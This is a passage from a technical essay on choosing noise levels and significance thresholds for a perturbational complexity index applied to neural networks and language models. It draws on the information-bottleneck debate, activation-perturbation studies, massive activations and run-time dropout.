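Sufficiently sensitive brain imaging analyses can have a similar problem. *Whole-brain, gray and white matter time-locked functional signal changes with simple tasks* reports significant changes in nearly all regions of the brain during simple tasks, including unexpected ones. The strongest changes were still in the expected places, such as the visual cortex for visual tasks, so the size of a response was informative even though nearly every region responded significantly.

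A simple remedy is to require a response to exceed a fixed fraction of σ, regardless of the number of trials. More trials would then make the measurement more accurate without lowering the threshold. With 150 trials, the formula gives 0.35σ for 1,000 entries and 0.44σ for 318,000, so a fraction in that range would imitate a session with a person. This settles n, but σ must still be chosen, and machine-learning researchers have argued for years about a similar choice.

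### The information-bottleneck dispute

According to the information-bottleneck theory of deep learning, a network trains in two phases. It first learns to fit its labels and then compresses, which means that its layers discard information about the input that the task doesn't need. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby reported both phases in small networks in 2017 and suggested that compression explains why trained networks do well on new data. Their measure was mutual information, the number of bits that a layer's activity T reveals about the input X:

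I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X)

H(T) is the entropy of the activity, and H(T | X) is the entropy that remains once the input is known. In a deterministic network, the input fixes the activity exactly. If the activity is continuous, the entropy of an exactly known value is minus infinity, so the mutual information is infinite. If the set of inputs is finite and each input produces its own pattern, the mutual information equals the entropy of the inputs. For the 4,096 equally likely inputs of the 2017 experiments, this is 12 bits, and training cannot change it.

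The reported values did change, because Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's activity into 30 bins before computing them. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues repeated the experiment in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2018) and found compression in networks of tanh units, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. As the weights grow during training, more of the activity falls into the two outermost bins, and the measured information decreases. They found no compression with ReLU units, which output zero for negative input and have no upper limit, although such networks also do well on new data.

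Saxe and colleagues then changed only the bins, keeping the same tanh network. When they spaced the bins evenly along each unit's input instead of its output, the compression disappeared from most layers. With bins as fine as the computer's number format, the information in most layers stayed at 12 bits. They call the choice of bins or noise "somewhat arbitrary", since the network uses neither.

Their argument about rescaling matters most for PCI. Dividing the weights into a hidden unit by 10 and multiplying the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the function a linear network computes. But the unit's activity becomes ten times smaller, while the added noise stays the same. With a noise variance of 0.1, which they used in some analyses, a unit whose activity has a variance of 1 carries 1.73 bits about its input before rescaling and 0.07 bits afterwards. PCI would be affected in the same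 way, because a response of 0.2 is above a threshold of 0.043, but in the rescaled network it shrinks to 0.02 and no longer counts. ReLU networks allow the same rescaling, so two networks that behave identically on every input could get different scores.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, added Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit during both training and measurement, so that the noise passed from layer to layer and the mutual information had a finite true value. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this noise, which is part of the network, with noise or binning used only for measurement.

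With noise of σ = 0.005 per unit, Goldfeld's tanh network compressed during training because its responses to inputs of the same class drew together until the noise made them indistinguishable. With σ doubled to 0.01, the same clusters formed, but the measured compression was very mild because the noise had already blurred neighbouring responses before they drew together. Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier binned values had measured this clustering, and that compression may not be what makes networks do well on new data.

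Even as a measure of clustering, binned information depends on bin size. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020) points out that if the bins are wider than the gaps between clusters, most responses fall into one bin and the estimate is close to zero. The original proponents know this objection well, and Shwartz-Ziv's thesis, *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), discusses it at length.

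Researchers have since tried to avoid the choice. In *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) replace the mutual information between input and activity with a measure based on synergy, the information that inputs carry only in combination. Their measure shows compression with all five types of unit they tried, while mutual information shows it only with tanh. They still estimate their measure by binning, because the alternatives would be too slow to run throughout training.

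Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, use units that can output only 0 or 1, so the information is finite without noise or bins. They trained 375 such networks and found compression in all their groups of experiments, with a drop of at least 25 percent in a large majority. But compressed networks did not consistently perform better on new data. With 10,000 test images, the estimates are reliable only for layers of up to about ten units. In much wider layers, they level off at the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network does.

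Binary units would also help with PCI. A pulse either flips a binary unit or doesn't, so comparing the run with a matched run without the pulse gives a table of zeros and ones (counting a flip in either direction as 1), and no separate significance threshold is needed. This works only for a small class of systems, because most networks in use have continuous units.

Researchers still disagree about whether ordinary networks show compression. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists studies that found it with ReLU units and studies that did not. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) applies the theory to language model training. There is little disagreement left that finite values in a deterministic network generally require an extra choice, such as bins or noise, and *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026)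 presents this as standard.

Arbitrariness is somewhat less of a problem for PCI than for mutual information, because the response to a pulse has a definite size even without noise. Only the threshold is arbitrary. But the threshold determines which parts of the response count toward the score, and changing σ by a factor of two could matter as much as it did for Goldfeld's network.

### Noise as the perturbation

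Effective information is a related measure that uses noise in place of the pulse. In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory*, Marrow, Michaud and Hoel (2020) compute it by setting every unit in one layer to random values and measuring how much information the next layer carries about them. The values are independent and as random as possible, so any information that reaches the next layer must have come through the connections. Because the noise is itself the perturbation, as in Phua's experiments, there is no baseline.

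Methods that inject noise into the network still have to sort the activity into bins. For a single connection, the number of bins sets the height of the curve of effective information against weight but hardly changes its shape. A ReLU connection, for example, transmits the most information at a weight of 1 whether there are 8, 16, 32 or 64 bins. A unit that copies its input exactly would transmit 3 bits with 8 bins and 6 bits with 64, and the value would keep growing with finer bins, as mutual information does.

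In a layer of 30 units connected to 30 others, however, the total information between individual pairs of units was about the same for any sufficiently large number of bins. This is probably because the other 29 randomized inputs act as noise for each pair, and the network's own weights determine the size of that noise. This is one of the few cases in which a deterministic network provides its own noise scale.

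Marrow and colleagues also checked how many noise samples they needed, a step worth copying when injecting noise for PCI. For the pairwise sum, they kept doubling the number of samples until another doubling would change the result by less than 5 percent. With 256 bins, this could take millions of samples. For the information between whole layers, they used 10 million samples and had to keep the layers small, so they shrank images of handwritten digits to five by five pixels and left out half of the digits.

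### Ways to choose σ

One option is to set σ in proportion to how much each unit varies over ordinary inputs, for example at a tenth of that variation. Rescaling a unit then also rescales its noise, which answers the objection that identical networks could get different scores. The fraction is still arbitrary, and a unit that never varies gets no noise.

Matching the noise of real hardware is less arbitrary if the network runs on noisy hardware. Analog chips, which compute with currents or light, are inherently noisy. *Walking Noise* (Borras, Klein and Fröning, 2022) studies how this noise affects networks, and describes analog chips as more energy-efficient than digital ones at up to 8 bits of precision. An experimenter could measure the baseline on an analog chip, but the noise would be hypothetical for a digital network. For instance, rounding to 8 bits over a range from −1 to 1 produces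 an error with a standard deviation of about 0.0023, 44 times smaller than the σ of 0.1 in the example above.

An experimenter could also raise σ until the network starts to fail at its task. Goldfeld's results for a network that classifies handwritten digits show how this might work:

| Noise per hidden unit | Errors among 10,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 51 |
| 0.2 | 86 |
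| 0.5 | 2,200 |

If noise must not measurably reduce accuracy, σ can be about 0.1. Borras and colleagues use a looser standard, the "midpoint noise level", at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its best value to guessing. For Goldfeld's network, the midpoint would be above 0.5, since the network still classified 78 percent of the images correctly at that level. The midpoint is a good measure of robustness but an odd noise level for measuring complexity, because the network performs its task poorly at that level.

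A tolerance rule has the advantage of tying σ to what the network does, but it also mixes robustness into the score. The more noise a network tolerates, the larger its σ and the higher its threshold. The tolerances of Phua's workspace agents differed more than tenfold in his main test, so their thresholds would too. The rule also uses a single σ for layers that may differ a lot. Borras and colleagues added noise to one layer at a time and found that the first and last layers generally tolerated less noise than the layers in between.

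The last option is to report the score over a range of σ instead of choosing one. *Short-Term Synaptic Plasticity Stabilizes Goal-Conditioned Dynamics in a Prefrontal Cortex-Inspired Reservoir Model* (2026) does this for a different measure, the success rate of a network that plans a series of steps. It tests eight noise levels, zero and seven that double from 0.001 to 0.064, and also tests noise in the connections and in the input. For PCI, a ranking of two networks that holds over the whole range would not depend on σ, but one that reverses within the range would be little evidence about the networks themselves.

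Reporting a range of scores seems most defensible, particularly if the experimenter expresses σ as a fraction of each unit's natural variability and keeps the number of trials fixed. This doesn't give a single score to compare with a brain's, but that comparison would mean little if σ were arbitrary.

### Whether the noise changes the network

Injected noise may change the system the experimenter wants to measure. For example, a ReLU unit whose total input is −0.05 outputs zero, so a very small pulse cannot pass through it. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to its input, the unit becomes active in 31 percent of trials and on average passes on about 31 percent of the pulse. The averaged table could then show a response along a route that is closed in the network without noise.

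Noise can improve a network's performance. Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, trained small networks to tell similar images apart and then replaced every weight with its sign, which reduced their accuracy to near chance. When they added moderate noise to the weights before taking the signs, accuracy rose. The noise had flipped the signs of the smallest weights, and flipping them deliberately had a similar effect. They compare this to stochastic resonance, in which noise helps a system respond to a weak signal. They report the benefit for networks whose weights were reduced to signs, so it may not carry over to ordinary networks.

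Training with noise changes what a network learns. Borras and colleagues found that networks trained with additive noise learned larger weights, which made the noise smaller relative to the signal. When they applied proportional noise to a single layer during training, some networks learned to split that layer's activity into two groups, one near zero and one far from it. When the noise was in certain layers, these networks lost no more than 10 percentage points of accuracy even at a σ of 10 billion. To score an existing network, an experimenter should therefore add the noise only after training.

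A good reply to the objection, at least in principle, is to reduce the noise and see whether the result changes. Goldfeld and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that, for noise below 0.1, their networks made about as many errors as the noiseless network and had similar internal activity.

For PCI the test can be stricter, because the experimenter can reduce the noise without changing the threshold. The threshold depends on σ/√n, so it is 0.043 for 100 trials at a σ of 0.1, 25 trials at 0.05, 4 trials at 0.02 or a single trial at 0.01. If the tables from these settings agree, apart from entries close to the threshold, the noise is not affecting the response. If they differ, the larger noise has changed the response. In the ReLU example, the share of the pulse that leaks through falls from 31 percent at a σ of 0.1 to less than one part in a million at 0.01.

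Some networks would fail the test at any practical noise level. If a recurrent network amplifies small differences, even very weak noise eventually makes its trials diverge, and the averaged response depends on how soon they do.

In a network that passes, the experimenter could leave out the noise, subtract a matched run and apply the threshold to the difference. Noise would still be useful for setting the units' relative thresholds, because a unit that amplifies noise from the rest of the network fluctuates more and needs a larger response to count as active. In a brain, the recording before the pulse determines both the relative thresholds and their overall level. Injected noise determines only the relative thresholds, so the experimenter still has to choose the overall level.

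## Variation across inputs as the baseline

Ordinary inputs might supply the overall level that injected noise does not determine, because a network's activity varies between inputs even when it repeats exactly for any single input. One could run the unperturbed network on many inputs, treat the spread of each unit's activity as its null distribution, and mark a response as 1 only if it exceeds that spread. Nobody seems to have computed PCI this way, but researchers have perturbed language models for other reasons, and their results are relevant to this method.

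In the simplest version, s(i) is the standard deviation of unit i over the set of inputs, and d(i, t) is the change that the pulse causes. The unit counts as active at time t if

|d(i, t)| > 3 · s(i)

The threshold of three standard deviations is a convention, and a high percentile of the recorded values would work as well. Rescaling a unit does not change the result, which is also true when noise is scaled to each unit's variation.

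### Large compared with what

A matched run already shows whether the pulse had an effect, so the experimenter uses a threshold based on inputs to test whether that effect is large compared with the ordinary differences between inputs.

The result then depends on which inputs are in the set. Suppose a unit has a standard deviation of 1 over varied prompts and 0.1 over paraphrases of one prompt, and the pulse changes it by 0.5:

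| Set of inputs | Standard deviation | Threshold | Response of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varied prompts | 1 | 3 | 0 (not significant) |
| Paraphrases of one prompt | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 (significant) |

Both results are correct. The pulse moves the unit much further than rewording the prompt does, but not nearly as far as the most unusual prompts do.

Researchers therefore choose a set of inputs instead of σ. This is probably better, since others can reuse a published set of prompts and the spread reflects the network's normal operation. But a set of questions about tax law would give smaller spreads than a sample of the whole web, so thresholds would be lower and more responses would be coded as 1.

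As with injected noise, the threshold should not shrink as the number of runs grows. If the experimenter averaged over n prompts and divided the threshold by √n, a response of 0.5 would become significant even in the varied set once n exceeded 36.

The spread across inputs can also be exactly zero. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) point out in *Deep Latents, Long Memory* that a transformer's activity at the first position depends only on the first token, in every layer. If all the prompts open with the same marker or instructions, they produce identical activity until the wording diverges, so any nonzero response before that point counts as significant.

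### Different inputs, or the same input twice

Applying the pulse to some inputs and not to others works poorly here. If the unit's values are normally distributed, in the varied set above it would exceed three standard deviations on about 0.27 percent of prompts without a pulse and about 0.64 percent with a pulse of 0.5. Roughly two of every five ones would therefore appear even without the pulse. Detecting the average shift of 0.5 at three standard errors would take more than 72 prompts in each group.

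Running each input twice, with and without the pulse, removes this problem because the input's contribution cancels. If the response averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across prompts, the mean of four pairs is 20 standard errors above zero. The remaining variation is in the response itself, which is useful to know because a pulse may have different effects on different texts.

The variation in paired differences across inputs makes a poor threshold, because even a response of one part in ten million would easily pass a consistency test if it had the same sign on every prompt. Pairing perturbed and unperturbed runs on the same input gives the best measurement of the response, d, but the scale, s, has to come from the spread of the unperturbed runs across the whole set of inputs.

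In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 300 Wikipedia passages with a copy in which they had changed characters, replaced words or shuffled tokens. When they left the copy unchanged, the models generated identical text from both versions, as expected from a properly matched pair.

Chan and colleagues also found that pairing can fail when a typing error changes how the software splits a word into tokens. The twentieth token of the damaged text may then no longer correspond to the twentieth token of the original. They cut both versions to 128 tokens, which makes the tables the same size but does not realign them, so they restricted one analysis to token replacement and shuffling. Adding a pulse to the internal activity avoids the problem because it does not change the text.

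### Earlier tokens as the pre-pulse period

A design closer to brain recordings uses a single text. The experimenter applies the pulse at, say, the 101st token and uses the spread of each unit's activation over the first 100 tokens as that unit's baseline. A pulse cannot alter earlier positions in a transformer, so the baseline contains none of the response.

The tokens are not interchangeable trials, however. Cagnetta and Acevedo measured how the similarity between a model's activity at two positions changes with the distance between them. In five language models, the similarity summed over all distances increased roughly monotonically with depth. They attribute this to features such as topic, which stay active over long stretches of text and are more common in deep layers. When they removed individual long-lasting features from the activity, the similarity fell.

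Correlated tokens provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If the correlation between neighbouring tokens is 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 for each further token of distance, 100 tokens determine a unit's average about as well as five independent tokens would, and its spread about as well as ten. Real correlations fade more slowly than this in deep layers, so the estimates would be worse there.

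Shuffling the tokens does not help. When Cagnetta and Acevedo did it as a control, only the similarity that comes from a text's overall average remained. A bootstrap that shuffles single tokens would likewise discard slow drifts, which are common in unperturbed text. If the topic changes just after the pulse, the raw activity moves away from its earlier average, and an experimenter using a shuffled baseline could mistake the change for a response. Subtracting a matched run prevents this mistake, and the earlier tokens then only set the scale.

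The spread of activity across tokens in one text is a biased scale because activity changes systematically as the text goes on. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activity occupies at each position across many texts. The number rose steadily with position but stayed almost constant in stationary artificial data. They could also reconstruct up to 80 percent of the variance at a token from the 500 tokens before it. A threshold from the opening of a text may therefore be too low for later tokens, and it is a poor guide to how much the activity would vary on a different subject.

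A unit's spread across inputs would be a more useful baseline if it predicted how strongly the unit responds. In physical systems at equilibrium, spontaneous fluctuations do determine the response to a weak push. Cagnetta and Acevedo propose testing for a similar relation in language models, but they note that a transformer is not an equilibrium system and caution against assuming that the relation holds.

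### When sampling enters

Random sampling of output tokens adds variation to a language model's activity only once the model takes the first sampled token as input. The model processes its prompt deterministically, so runs with different seeds are identical throughout the prompt and cannot supply a null distribution there.

Runs with different seeds differ because they continue with different texts. The spread between them starts at zero and grows as the texts diverge, so a threshold based on it would depend on how many tokens the model had already written.

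To keep chance from affecting the comparison, the experimenter can record the random numbers and reuse them. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method in which the software adds a separate random number to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. When both runs use the same numbers, the pulse can change the chosen token only if it raises another token's odds relative to that one. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses the same method to rewrite student essays, reusing the stored numbers after the model's input is changed. Feeding both runs a fixed text is simpler, but reusing the numbers also works when the experimenter wants to study what the model writes.

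A recent study of language models with measures from neuroscience shows how much can depend on this. Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, recorded 128 units of GPT-2-medium while it wrote 256 tokens. They did not compute PCI or apply a pulse. Their index combines how long correlations in the activity last with how much the synchrony between units fluctuates, and they compared it across five conditions:

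| Condition | Prompts | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | Proofs, puzzles, plans | Nothing |
| Repetition | Instructions to repeat a word or phrase | Prompts, and slightly less random sampling |
| Noisy | As in the complex condition | Much more random sampling |
| Pruned | As in the complex condition | 12 of 16 attention heads removed in each of the last four blocks |
| Weight noise | As in the complex condition | Random changes to the weights of the last four blocks |

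Each condition had 15 runs, with prompts drawn at random with replacement from a set of ten, so a typical condition included about eight different prompts. The runs were not paired. Ugail and Howard acknowledge that variation between runs mixes the effects of sampling and prompts.

Ugail and Howard damaged blocks 20 to 23 but recorded from blocks 1, 4, 7 and 10. Activity in a transformer passes only from earlier blocks to later ones, so the recorded activity would have been identical if both models had read the same text. The damage could affect the recordings only by changing which words the model wrote and then read. They suggest "altered token trajectories" as a plausible explanation for one odd result, in which the pruned model scored higher than the intact one in the earliest blocks, but the architecture allows no other explanation for any effect of the damage.

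The differences between the damaged and intact models were not statistically significant. Of the four reported comparisons with the complex condition, only the one with noisy sampling remained significant after correction. The statistics also need checking, because the published averages and standard errors imply a difference of about 7.9 standard errors between complex prompts and repetition, but the reported test gives 2.48.

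### Units with very large activations

Any threshold shared by all units has to cope with a few whose values are enormous. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, ran models on 100 texts and found units thousands of times more active than the median, always at the same places in the network:

| Model and unit | Mean | Standard deviation | Three standard deviations |
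|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, largest | 2,556.8 | 141.0 | 423 |
| LLaMA2-7B, median | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| LLaMA2-13B, largest | −1,277.5 | 14.6 | 44 |
| LLaMA2-13B, median | −0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The largest units vary little relative to their size, but their standard deviations are still far above those of ordinary units. If the experimenter set a single threshold for LLaMA2-7B from the largest fluctuation in any unit, an ordinary unit would have to change by more than a thousand times its own standard deviation to count as significant. The table would be almost empty regardless of the pulse's effect. Casali's procedure avoids this problem in brains by scaling every source before taking the maximum, and the same step is essential here.

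Scaling the threshold by unit is not quite enough if a unit's spread comes from differences between token positions. In LLaMA2-13B, the huge values occur only at the first token. Over a text of 100 tokens, a unit at −1,277.5 on the first token and near zero on the rest has a standard deviation of about 127. A threshold of three standard deviations would be 381, even at the 99 positions where the unit behaves like any other. Leaving out the first token would fix this case, but some models also have massive activations at full stops, line breaks or words such as "and". It would be safer to calculate a separate spread for each type of token, or to use a percentile that ignores rare extremes.

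These units can safely be left out of the table but not removed from the network. When Sun and colleagues set four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B to zero, average accuracy on five tests fell from 68.95 to 36.75 percent. Setting them to their usual values instead left accuracy at 68.94 percent, so they seem to act as constants that the rest of the network relies on. Chan and colleagues likewise left the five most variable dimensions out of their comparison of activity in the two versions of a text.

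A pulse might also create a massive activation. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found that a layer's output contains massive activations when a single input value at that layer is extreme enough. A pulse that made this value extreme enough at an ordinary token could produce a response thousands of times larger than the usual spread, in just a few units. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it would be worth checking before interpreting a very large response.

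The same distortion can affect the size of the pulse. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) sets the size of an injected vector as a multiple of the typical length of the activity vector at that layer, which is a sensible way to make pulses comparable between layers. If "typical" meant the average over all tokens, one first token with a massive activation could double it, while the median would hardly change.

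### How large a perturbation has to be

The spread over inputs would be a more convincing scale if networks responded differently to changes of that size than to smaller ones. Some evidence suggests that language models do. Most of it concerns the residual stream, which is the running total of activity that each layer adds its output to, kept separately for each token.

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) rotated GPT-2's activation vector in random directions at an early layer and measured the change in the model's predictions. The predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, which moves the vector by 68 percent of its length. When they started from artificial activations with realistic statistics instead of activations from real text, the predictions began to change immediately.

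Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, gradually moved a model's activity for one prompt towards its activity for another. When the prompts were dissimilar, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word instead of "very", the output stayed nearly constant, changed abruptly and then stayed nearly constant again. They call the flat parts stable regions. Models with random weights showed none. The boundaries sharpened with training and with model size, although Gemma models were an exception.

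These results roughly support a threshold based on varied prompts. The abrupt change tends to come around the middle of the path, so a pulse has to cover much of the distance between two ordinary inputs before the output switches. The results give less support to a threshold based on paraphrases, because Janiak and colleagues found an almost linear change between similar prompts, with no boundary that could mark a response as large.

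*Chaos in reason* (2026) follows small disturbances through a model's layers and finds that, in the middle of the network, their size is proportional to their starting size until they become so small that rounding dominates. The response is therefore not zero even in a stable region, and the experimenter needs a threshold above zero there too.

The response also depends on where the experimenter records it. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus: Where and How They Emerge*, repeated the experiment in GPT-2 Large and found that the plateaus and the jump between them become clearer with every layer between the disturbance and the recording. Holding the output of the feed-forward blocks constant made the plateaus disappear, while doing the same to the attention blocks had little effect. The same disturbance could therefore produce a gradual response just after the layer it enters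 and an all-or-nothing response near the output.

Two pulses of equal length can also have very different effects. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, disturbed activity at about 2 million tokens and found that completely random directions changed the predictions less than random directions with the same correlations between units as real activity. They also found a flaw in earlier work by Heimersheim and Mendel, who had used the difference between a new activity pattern and the original one as a direction, so part of every disturbance removed the original activity. Heimersheim has since said that this may explain much of the earlier finding that directions towards real activity are especially sensitive. Lee and Heimersheim avoid the flaw by taking the difference between two unrelated patterns.

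Such controls could supply their own null distribution. The experimenter would apply many random pulses of the same length as the test pulse and mark a response to the test pulse only if it exceeded the 99th percentile of responses to the random ones. This works if the test pulse was chosen for a reason, for example because it lies along a direction that represents a concept. If the test pulse is also random, about 1 percent of cells pass whatever the network does, because the experimenter is comparing random pulses with one another.

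A single threshold may not work for every direction, even when the directions are chosen. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) first used a single threshold taken from random directions. The most and least sensitive directions differed by a factor of up to about 70 in their effect on the predictions, so some never reached the threshold and others crossed it almost immediately. They switched to a separate threshold for each pair of directions, set at half the smaller of the two maximum responses. This works for comparing the shapes of the responses, but it would not work for PCI, because a threshold that scales with the response makes every pulse look equally strong.

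Chan and colleagues show the same dependence on direction in text. They replaced tokens with ones chosen to confuse the model and, as a control, with random tokens at the same positions. At a 30 percent replacement rate, GPT-2's average error in predicting the next token (its negative log-likelihood) rose from 3.9 to 8.5 with random tokens and to 11.0 with the chosen ones. The size of the effect also depends on how it is measured. Replacing tokens and replacing whole words at random changed the generated text by about the same amount, but replacing tokens raised the prediction error considerably more.

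A threshold applied unit by unit can miss a large effect. If a pulse moves each of 4,000 units by one standard deviation, none of them passes a threshold of three, yet the combined change has a length of about 63 standard deviations. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a similar effect in real models, where small changes spread over thousands of directions could alter the predictions more than completely randomizing a few directions closely tied to the output. Such a pulse would leave the table empty and have a PCI of zero under Casali's entropy floor, even though it had changed the model's output. Reporting the total size of the response alongside the score would at least reveal the problem.

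## Dropout as a source of trial-to-trial variation

Networks trained with dropout have already learned to work with a kind of noise. At each training step, dropout silences each unit with probability q and multiplies the activity of the rest by 1/(1−q), which keeps the average activity the same. This stops units from relying too heavily on one another and makes the network less likely to memorize its training examples. Developers normally switch dropout off after training, which makes the network deterministic.

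An experimenter can also leave dropout on after training. Each run then silences a new random set of units, called a mask, so activity varies slightly between runs. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, interpreted dropout training as approximate Bayesian inference, so the spread of a network's outputs over many masks estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. For PCI, each mask could serve as one trial, and the experimenter could bootstrap the runs without the pulse to set a threshold, as with injected noise. Nobody seems to have done this, but researchers have tested transformers with dropout left on.

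### How much noise a mask adds

Suppose a unit has activity a without dropout. With dropout it outputs 0 with probability q and a/(1−q) otherwise. Its mean is still a, but the mean of its square is a²/(1−q), so

variance = a²/(1−q) − a² = a² · q/(1−q)

At q = 0.1 the variance is a²/9, so the standard deviation is one third of the unit's activity. At q = 0.5, the rate in the original 2012 proposal, the standard deviation equals the activity.

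For 150 trials and 1,000 equally active units, the threshold formula for injected noise gives about 0.12a. The exact threshold is nearer 0.10a, because a unit's average can be at most 0.11a above normal, which happens when no mask silences it.

Since the noise is proportional to activity, rescaling a unit doesn't change the table, as it can with additive noise of a fixed size.

The threshold also depends on whether the experimenter records a unit before or after its own mask. A unit recorded before its mask fluctuates only because of the masks on its inputs. *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (Vasylenko, Lindemann and colleagues, 2026) calculates this variance as the product of q/(1−q), the mean squared activity of the inputs, and the sum of the squared weights. For a unit with 100 equal inputs and equal weights, the standard deviation at q = 0.1 is one thirtieth of the total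 input. Recording before the unit's own mask would therefore make the threshold about ten times lower.

### Silent units

The formula gives no noise when a is zero. A silent unit may still fluctuate because of noise from earlier units, but that noise is often too weak to activate it.

Suppose a ReLU unit has 100 inputs, each with an activity of 1, half of them weighted 0.1 and half −0.1. The inputs cancel on average, but dropout noise at q = 0.1 gives their sum a standard deviation of 0.33. If the unit has a constant bias of −2, only a fluctuation of six standard deviations would activate it, so it is inactive in practically every trial and its significance threshold is zero. A pulse that raises its input by 1.5 then activates it in about 7 percent of trials. The average response is 0.01 and counts as significant, whereas a response of 0.05 in a unit with an activity of 1 does not.

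Units with smooth activation functions rarely output exactly zero, but those that are nearly silent still have thresholds near zero. Active units can also have a threshold of zero if dropout adds no noise to their layer. For example, one method in *RewardUQ* (2026) places its only mask just before a language model's output layer. This is enough to estimate uncertainty about the output, but it leaves all the earlier layers without noise. A minimum threshold for every unit would solve both problems, but the experimenter would have to choose that minimum.

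### Noise from the network's own training

In a network trained with dropout, masks recreate the training conditions, so they are less likely than other noise to push the network into states it has never been in. The training recipe also sets q, so an experimenter can't adjust it to get a preferred score, as they could with the level of injected noise.

The experimenter still has to choose the number of trials, since training doesn't determine it, and the threshold falls as that number grows. The dropout rate itself may be little more than a convention. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 all used 0.1, and Elhoushi, Pretko and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Drop Dropout* that GPT-3 and OPT kept settings inherited from the original transformer.

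Even the usual rate can badly disrupt a network when dropout is left on. Caiado and Hahsler (2026), in *Dropout Robustness and Cognitive Profiling of Transformer Models via Stochastic Inference*, fine-tuned 19 transformers with at most 355 million parameters to judge whether an answer to a question, or the continuation of a scene, was correct. They then ran every test item under 100 masks. At a rate of 0.1, accuracy was lower than without dropout in 10 of the 19 models. Five of them lost the most:

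| Model | Accuracy without dropout (%) | Accuracy with dropout at 0.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base-SQuAD2 | 73.5 | 49.7 |
| ALBERT-base-v2 | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| ELECTRA-base | 73.5 | 67.3 |
| SpanBERT-base | 74.5 | 70.1 |

Guessing would give 50 percent, so the first two models lost essentially all their ability. The smaller drops could be partly chance, since the test had only 200 items. Averaged over all 19 models, accuracy on the factual questions fell from 80.4 percent without dropout to 79.2 percent at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 53.3 percent at 0.6. The other half of the test is uninformative because the models scored about 50 percent on it even without dropout.

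ALBERT's accuracy varied between runs even with dropout supposedly off, so some randomness was probably still active. GPT-Neo's accuracy didn't vary at all with dropout on. Its answers may be stable, or the setting may have had no effect in that model. Anyone using dropout as a baseline can check for both problems by comparing a model's internal activity between two runs.

Masked runs can also differ from ordinary runs on average. Many transformers apply dropout just before a normalization layer, which scales the activity to a standard size. Masking increases the mean square of the activity, so the normalization shrinks it more. Vasylenko and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the average input to the next layer by approximately

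1 / √(1 + κ · q/(1−q))

where κ is the mean square of the part that the mask acts on, divided by the mean square of the whole. At q = 0.1 and κ = 1, the average falls by about 5 percent. An experimenter who compared masked runs with the pulse to an ordinary run without it could mistake this shift for a response. Both sets of runs need masks, and using the same mask for both runs in a pair isolates the pulse's effect, much as a shared random seed does.

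### Masks as temporary lesions

A mask also removes routes through which the pulse could travel. If the only route passes through ten units in a row that are subject to dropout, the pulse gets through in about 35 percent of trials at q = 0.1. When it does, the scaling makes it almost three times as large. In a linear network the average over trials is therefore correct, although no single trial resembles it. Networks with many parallel routes are less affected. In a nonlinear network, silencing a unit that inhibits others may also open a route that is normally closed, and injected noise can have the same effect.

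The Bayesian interpretation strengthens this objection because it treats each mask as a different network drawn from a range of networks that could explain the training data. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty, accordingly lists run-time dropout under uncertainty about a model's parameters. Under this interpretation, the spread between masks is more like the differences between several brains than the fluctuations of one. The simulated brain slices that differed in wiring had the same limitation.

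The interpretation also depends on Gal and Ghahramani's assumption that dropout comes before every layer of weights. Common transformer software applies dropout to the output of each attention or feed-forward block, so some layers of weights inside the blocks have no dropout directly before them. The mathematical equivalence therefore doesn't strictly cover transformers built this way.

An experimenter can measure how much the dropout masks change the response by also running the intact network with and without the pulse and applying the same thresholds. If many cells in the resulting table disagree with the table from the masked runs, the masks have changed the response being measured.

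### Binary and continuous dropout

The closest published use of dropout as a noise source comes from the dispute over the information bottleneck. The mutual information between a deterministic network's input and its activity can be infinite. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (Adilova, Geiger and Fischer, 2023) investigated whether dropout could make it finite without the Gaussian noise that Goldfeld and colleagues had added.

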